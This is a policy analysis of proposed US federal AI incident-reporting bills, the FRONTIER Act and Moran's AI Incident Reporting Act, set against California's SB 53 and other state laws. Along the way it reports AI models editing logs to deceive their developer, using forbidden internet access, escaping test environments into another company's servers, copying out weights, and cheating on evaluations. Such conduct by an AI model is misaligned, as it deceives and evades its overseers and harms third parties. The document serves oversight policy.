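In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, as California's law does. It would also protect whistleblowers and limit state AI laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

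On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's rules for frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and cut the deadline to 72 hours. The text is dated July 22, the day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The breach may have influenced the final changes, but the bill is so long that the sponsors must have written most of it earlier.

Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced his bill on June 25, before the breach. He argued in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* (Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran) that the country had no formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced model.

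FRONTIER (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026) and Moran's bill (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2026) both went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Another proposal was only an outline, not yet a bill, when Rep. Sara Jacobs' office announced it on November 19 (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

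### FRONTIER's four categories

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident but changes some of the conditions.

| Category | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Unauthorized access, modification or copying that results in death or bodily injury | The same acts, whether or not anyone is hurt |
| Catastrophic risk | Harm from the materialization of a catastrophic risk | The same words, but with a wider definition of the risk |
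| Loss of control | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Any loss of control |
| Deception of the developer | Only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, among other conditions | The same |

The change to the weights category closes the clearest gap in the state laws, because a developer would have to report a theft even if no one had been injured. The wording also covers trivial cases, such as an employee who opens a file of weights without permission and closes it a minute later. That would count as "unauthorized access", and the bill has no exception for it.

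The catastrophic-risk category looks unchanged, but its definition now includes cyber weapons. Unlike the state laws, FRONTIER could therefore cover a human-directed cyberattack if the model helped develop the weapon in ways that weren't publicly available. The bill leaves unclear whether the harm must itself exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion. This ambiguity matters less than it does in California, because the categories for model weights and loss of control would cover many of the same events at an earlier stage.

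FRONTIER doesn't change the deception category, so the company whose model edited its logs could still argue that the episode didn't qualify. Its duty to report might then depend on whether the episode was also a loss of control, a term the bill doesn't define.

### Does leaving a test environment count as loss of control?

It probably does if the model got out in a way its developer hadn't planned.

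The bill's definition of an incident probably covers models that a company is still testing. Its definition of catastrophic risk lists "evading control" of a developer or user, which describes a model that gets past the barriers around a test. The section on state laws refers to loss of control over "a deployed model", but the definition of an incident leaves out "deployed", and courts usually treat such differences as meaningful. Developers must also state on the report form whether the incident involved internal use.

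A developer could reasonably reply that it hasn't lost control of a model it can still switch off. On that view, an agent that reached a forbidden website for ten minutes before an engineer stopped it was never out of control. The developer could also reasonably reply that FRONTIER covers only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", and that an unreleased prototype may be neither. This second reply is weak for a model that has just broken into another company's servers over the internet, and courts read that phrase broadly anyway. The first reply is stronger, and only a definition of loss of control would resolve it.

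The deception category exempts evaluations designed to elicit deception, but the loss-of-control category has no such exemption for planned tests. If a researcher asks a model to break out of a sealed environment and it succeeds, the natural reading is that nobody lost control, because the model did what it was told. The bill should say this explicitly, because developers do run such tests and a cautious lawyer might advise them to report every successful escape.

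In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using forbidden internet access. If that counted as a loss of control under the broad reading, a report would have been due about three days later, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

### FRONTIER's deadlines and fines

FRONTIER's 72-hour deadline starts when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Illinois uses the same trigger, so the report on the chemical plant accident would again be due at hour 92.

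The 24-hour alert also improves, because it depends on the definition of an incident. Unlike the state alerts, it would cover the theft of model weights by people who planned to use them to release a pathogen. But FRONTIER requires companies to alert a law enforcement agency, so a company that called the fire department about a gas leak would technically have to call the police too.

Under FRONTIER, it is also even less clear than in California and New York whether a developer that gives the alert must still file the ordinary report, because the bill requires that report "except as provided in" the paragraph on emergencies.

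The fines would fix two weaknesses in the state laws by applying to every frontier developer, not just large ones, and by counting each day of a continuing violation separately. A report filed ten days late could bring fines of up to $10 million, so a company that had missed the deadline would still have a reason to file quickly. Courts could also order a developer to comply.

Incident reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to limit access to staff with a need to know. The bill exempts outside assessors' reports from the Freedom of Information Act but not incident reports, so a company would have to rely on the Act's general exemption for confidential business information. The omission looks like an oversight, since the bill describes the reporting channel as confidential.

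### Moran's seven-day bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would not fix its coverage by computing power. The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to set thresholds, based mainly on what models can do, and to designate the models and developers that exceed them. Those developers would have seven days to report from when they knew or reasonably believed that any of these had occurred:

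- The model behaves as if it is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or get access it shouldn't have.
- Someone gets unauthorized access to the weights, steals them, or makes an attempt with a credible prospect of success. A model that tries to copy out its own weights also counts.
- The model shows capabilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
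- Without prompting, the model shows that it can greatly speed up AI research, in a way that could have serious implications for security.
- One of these events or harms was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, but luck or an outsider prevented it, not the developer's safeguards.

The Secretary could add other events by regulation. The last item is a near-miss rule, which none of the enacted AI laws contains. It is well drafted because it leaves out cases where the safeguards worked. A developer has nothing to report under this item if a filter blocks a dangerous request, but if the filter fails and the user gives up anyway, the developer must report it because it has learned that the filter is broken.

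The next table compares the laws on four events, assuming that the Secretary has designated the model under Moran's bill.

| Event | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves nearly copy a model's weights, but fail to get in | Not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable if they had a credible prospect |
| A model hides its actions from its developer during ordinary internal work | Only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | The same, unless it also counts as loss of control | Reportable |
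| A model leaves a test environment unexpectedly and hurts nobody | Not reportable, unless it meets the deception conditions | Probably reportable | Reportable |
| A test shows that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon | Not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable if the help could pose a serious risk to security or public safety |

The fourth row resembles the dangerous-threshold category that California legislators dropped in 2025.

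The bill's seven-day deadline is longer than New York's and shorter than California's. The Secretary could shorten it for any event and would have to require faster reports where there was an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, but the bill doesn't specify how much faster. After receiving one of these urgent reports, the Secretary would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs. Because the 48 hours start when the department receives the report, Congress might not hear about an urgent threat until nine days after the developer discovers it, unless the Secretary sets a shorter deadline for developers.

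The bill would make reports more useful than those under the state laws by requiring a developer to describe the event, its cause and any security implications, as far as it knew them, and to send supplements as it learned more. In return, nobody could use the report as evidence against the developer, and no government could use it to regulate the developer or take enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Agencies could still use the report to respond to a danger, and a plaintiff could still sue on evidence found independently.

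This is a generous bargain, and the evidence rule should encourage candor. But the ban on using reports to regulate goes too far, because it could let a developer challenge a later rule by arguing that its own report prompted the rule.

### Which state duties would FRONTIER displace?

FRONTIER would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes the clause as aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

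If the clause works as intended, developers would no longer owe incident reports to California, New York or Illinois. They would also no longer owe the 24-hour alerts, which are reports to a government body about safety incidents, or the regular summaries of internal risk, which fall under transparency, another of the three areas. States could keep general laws that don't target AI companies. They could also keep their public reporting channels, because those impose no duties on developers. A developer whose model injured a worker would still have to follow ordinary workplace-safety rules.

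The word "new" is a problem for the sponsors. SB 53 was in force before FRONTIER existed, so California could argue that the law's obligations aren't new. The word "enforce" and the sponsors' summary both suggest that the bill covers existing laws too, but the summary isn't legally binding. "New" might also mean additional to the federal duties, in which case a state might be able to keep a requirement that federal law already imposed. Congress could avoid litigation over the word by deleting it or by naming the affected state laws in the bill.

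The ban on state rules is also much wider than the federal duty that would replace them. It protects developers of any AI model, while FRONTIER requires reports only from those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The ban also covers "material failure of a safety mitigation", which isn't itself a reportable incident under the federal rules. States therefore couldn't require reports of failed safeguards, or of thefts from smaller developers, and the federal government wouldn't require them either. The gap could grow, because the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it.

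The bill would also give the Commerce Department 180 days to set up its reporting channel, but it doesn't delay preemption until the channel opens. For up to six months, or longer if the department ran late, developers could be free of the state duties and have nowhere to send a federal report.

### One national rule, or several?

Supporters of FRONTIER want one standard in place of a patchwork, as Rep. Jay Obernolte's office put it when he introduced the bill. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) makes a related case on OpenAI's behalf for "reverse federalism," in which states settle on similar rules while the federal government develops a national one.

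The federal government's expertise is a better reason for a national rule than the prospect of fewer filings. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to lead on incidents that threaten national security, because states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to handle them. A national rule would also protect people in the many states that have no frontier AI law.

FRONTIER would still let a state attorney general opt in to receive the federal reports and sue for the fines, though a suit by the US Attorney General over the same violations would take priority. California's attorney general could therefore learn of a theft of model weights that SB 53 doesn't require anyone to report.

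One argument against displacing state law is that the states acted first. FRONTIER's categories came from California, and its deadline matches New York's. If a broad federal ban on state AI laws had existed in 2024, Congress would have had far less to copy. The June draft's limit on state laws would have ended after three years, but FRONTIER's has no end date, so a mistake in the federal definition would last until Congress fixed it. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the preemption language controversial and criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Employees could use the public channel to report an incident, but FRONTIER wouldn't protect them from being fired for it.

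Governments would learn more about incidents under FRONTIER than they do now under the three state laws, but the bill could achieve this without preemption. Moran's bill, for example, would create a federal duty and leave state reporting duties in place. California and New York could also accept federal reporting through their federal-equivalence clauses. If Congress insists on preemption, it should at least limit it to developers that owe federal reports and delay it until the federal reporting channel is working.

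### OpenAI's request to California

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had lobbied against the year before (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It wanted the law to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that this monitoring would look for conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

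That closely describes the Hugging Face breach. But if California adopted the request without changing its definition of an incident, OpenAI would have to monitor for another breach and might still not have to report it to the state. Monitoring would make a wider reporting duty work better, because a developer that doesn't monitor its tests may never discover an incident that starts the reporting deadline.

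Darren Kimura, who runs the AI-control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements would raise costs for smaller developers and could create a regulatory "moat" around established ones, though he accepted that the protections might be needed. His worry is reasonable, since OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But it applies much more to constant monitoring than to filing a report, and legislators could limit the monitoring duty to large frontier developers.

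OpenAI made its request ten days before the end of California's legislative session, and no amendment to SB 53's reporting rules appears to have followed. Legislators passed another AI bill, SB 813, on August 30, and it became law on September 9, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), but it doesn't appear to change what developers must report. Any amendment must now come from the new legislature, which convenes on December 7.

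### Power to revise the definition and to investigate

Arnold and Llerena want an agency to be able to revise what counts as an incident. Reports are most valuable when they contain something unexpected, which legislators can't list in a statute in advance. An event worth reporting this year may also be routine in three years.

Moran's bill gives the Secretary this power, but it leaves so much to regulation that the reporting duty couldn't work until the Secretary had designated the models. The federal cyber-reporting law shows how long such a wait can last. FRONTIER's definition is complete on the day the bill becomes law, but the Under Secretary could add only to the contents of a report, not to the list of incidents. A better law would have a definition that applied at once and would let an agency extend it.

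Officials also need a way to follow up, because after a serious incident they often learn what to ask only once they have read the first report. Arnold and Llerena recommend investigative powers for this reason. Moran's bill allows subpoenas and inspections, but only to check whether a developer has complied with the reporting duty. That might be enough to get most of the facts, since officials can't tell whether a report is complete without seeing the records behind it. FRONTIER includes no subpoena power for following up on an incident report.

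FRONTIER would give the Secretary of Commerce a much stronger power to act. The Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods. This power is only weakly linked to incident reporting. Licensed outside assessors, which only the very largest developers must hire, would have to refer such a danger to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Under Secretary would receive every incident report but would have no similar duty to pass one on to the Secretary.

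### A wider scope with slower deadlines

FRONTIER widens the scope and shortens California's deadline. Arnold and Llerena would also widen the scope, but with longer deadlines for all but the most severe incidents. They would let companies delay the full account until the event was over or officials asked for it if reporting early would interfere with containing the problem. They favor reports on a fixed schedule for what companies learn about unreleased models.

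This is sensible for most of what a wider definition would add. A test result showing that a model has become better at biology will be just as informative in a month. It is less convincing for the breach itself, because Hugging Face was still working out what had happened to its servers and other companies might have been next. The theft of a model's weights is even more urgent, because the thieves can make more copies every day.

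Thefts and escapes that affect other companies justify a brief notice within 72 hours, followed by a required update. Dangerous capabilities that appear in tests could go into the summaries of internal risk that large developers already send California. Both federal bills mostly rely on a single deadline, which will be either too slow for a theft or needlessly fast for a test result.

### Objections to a wider scope

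OpenAI counted more than 80 losses of control during testing. As a rough estimate, if five developers each had 80 a year, FRONTIER could produce 400 reports a year, or about eight a week. The Under Secretary would have to review every one, but a small staff could manage that, and officials would probably learn more from the pattern across 400 losses of control than from any single report.

This objection applies more strongly to Moran's bill. Its items on capabilities and near misses require a serious risk, but its first item, on evading oversight and circumventing safeguards, has no minimum severity. Arnold and Llerena note that the evaluator METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. An AI agent that does this while working for millions of customers could generate thousands of reportable events a day. The bill requires the Secretary to avoid undue burden,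 so a regulation might let developers report minor cases in batches, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, but it would be safer to put batch reporting in the statute.

Moran's exemption for routine test failures is a good answer to the worry that a reporting duty would discourage testing. It applies only if the evaluation was designed to elicit the behavior and was its sole cause, customers weren't using the model, and the behavior doesn't suggest the model would do something similar after release. The last condition requires judgment, but a developer should make that judgment anyway before releasing the model. FRONTIER could adopt the same wording for loss of control.

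The hardest objection to answer is that a wider reporting duty gives a company more reason not to look for incidents. A developer that cut back its monitoring would form fewer reasonable beliefs that an incident had occurred, so it would have fewer reports to file. It might also train its models on the escapes it caught, which could teach them to escape unnoticed. Arnold and Llerena see a similar danger in any duty that begins only when a company carries out a risk assessment, since the company can skip the assessment or do it badly. They propose minimum requirements for the assessment. OpenAI's monitoring proposal would set minimum requirements for tests, and outside audits could check that companies were actually monitoring. Moran's limits on using reports as evidence would reduce the legal risk of finding and reporting an incident.

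The existing state laws also give a developer an incentive not to investigate what happened to its stolen weights. FRONTIER would reduce that incentive by making the theft itself reportable.
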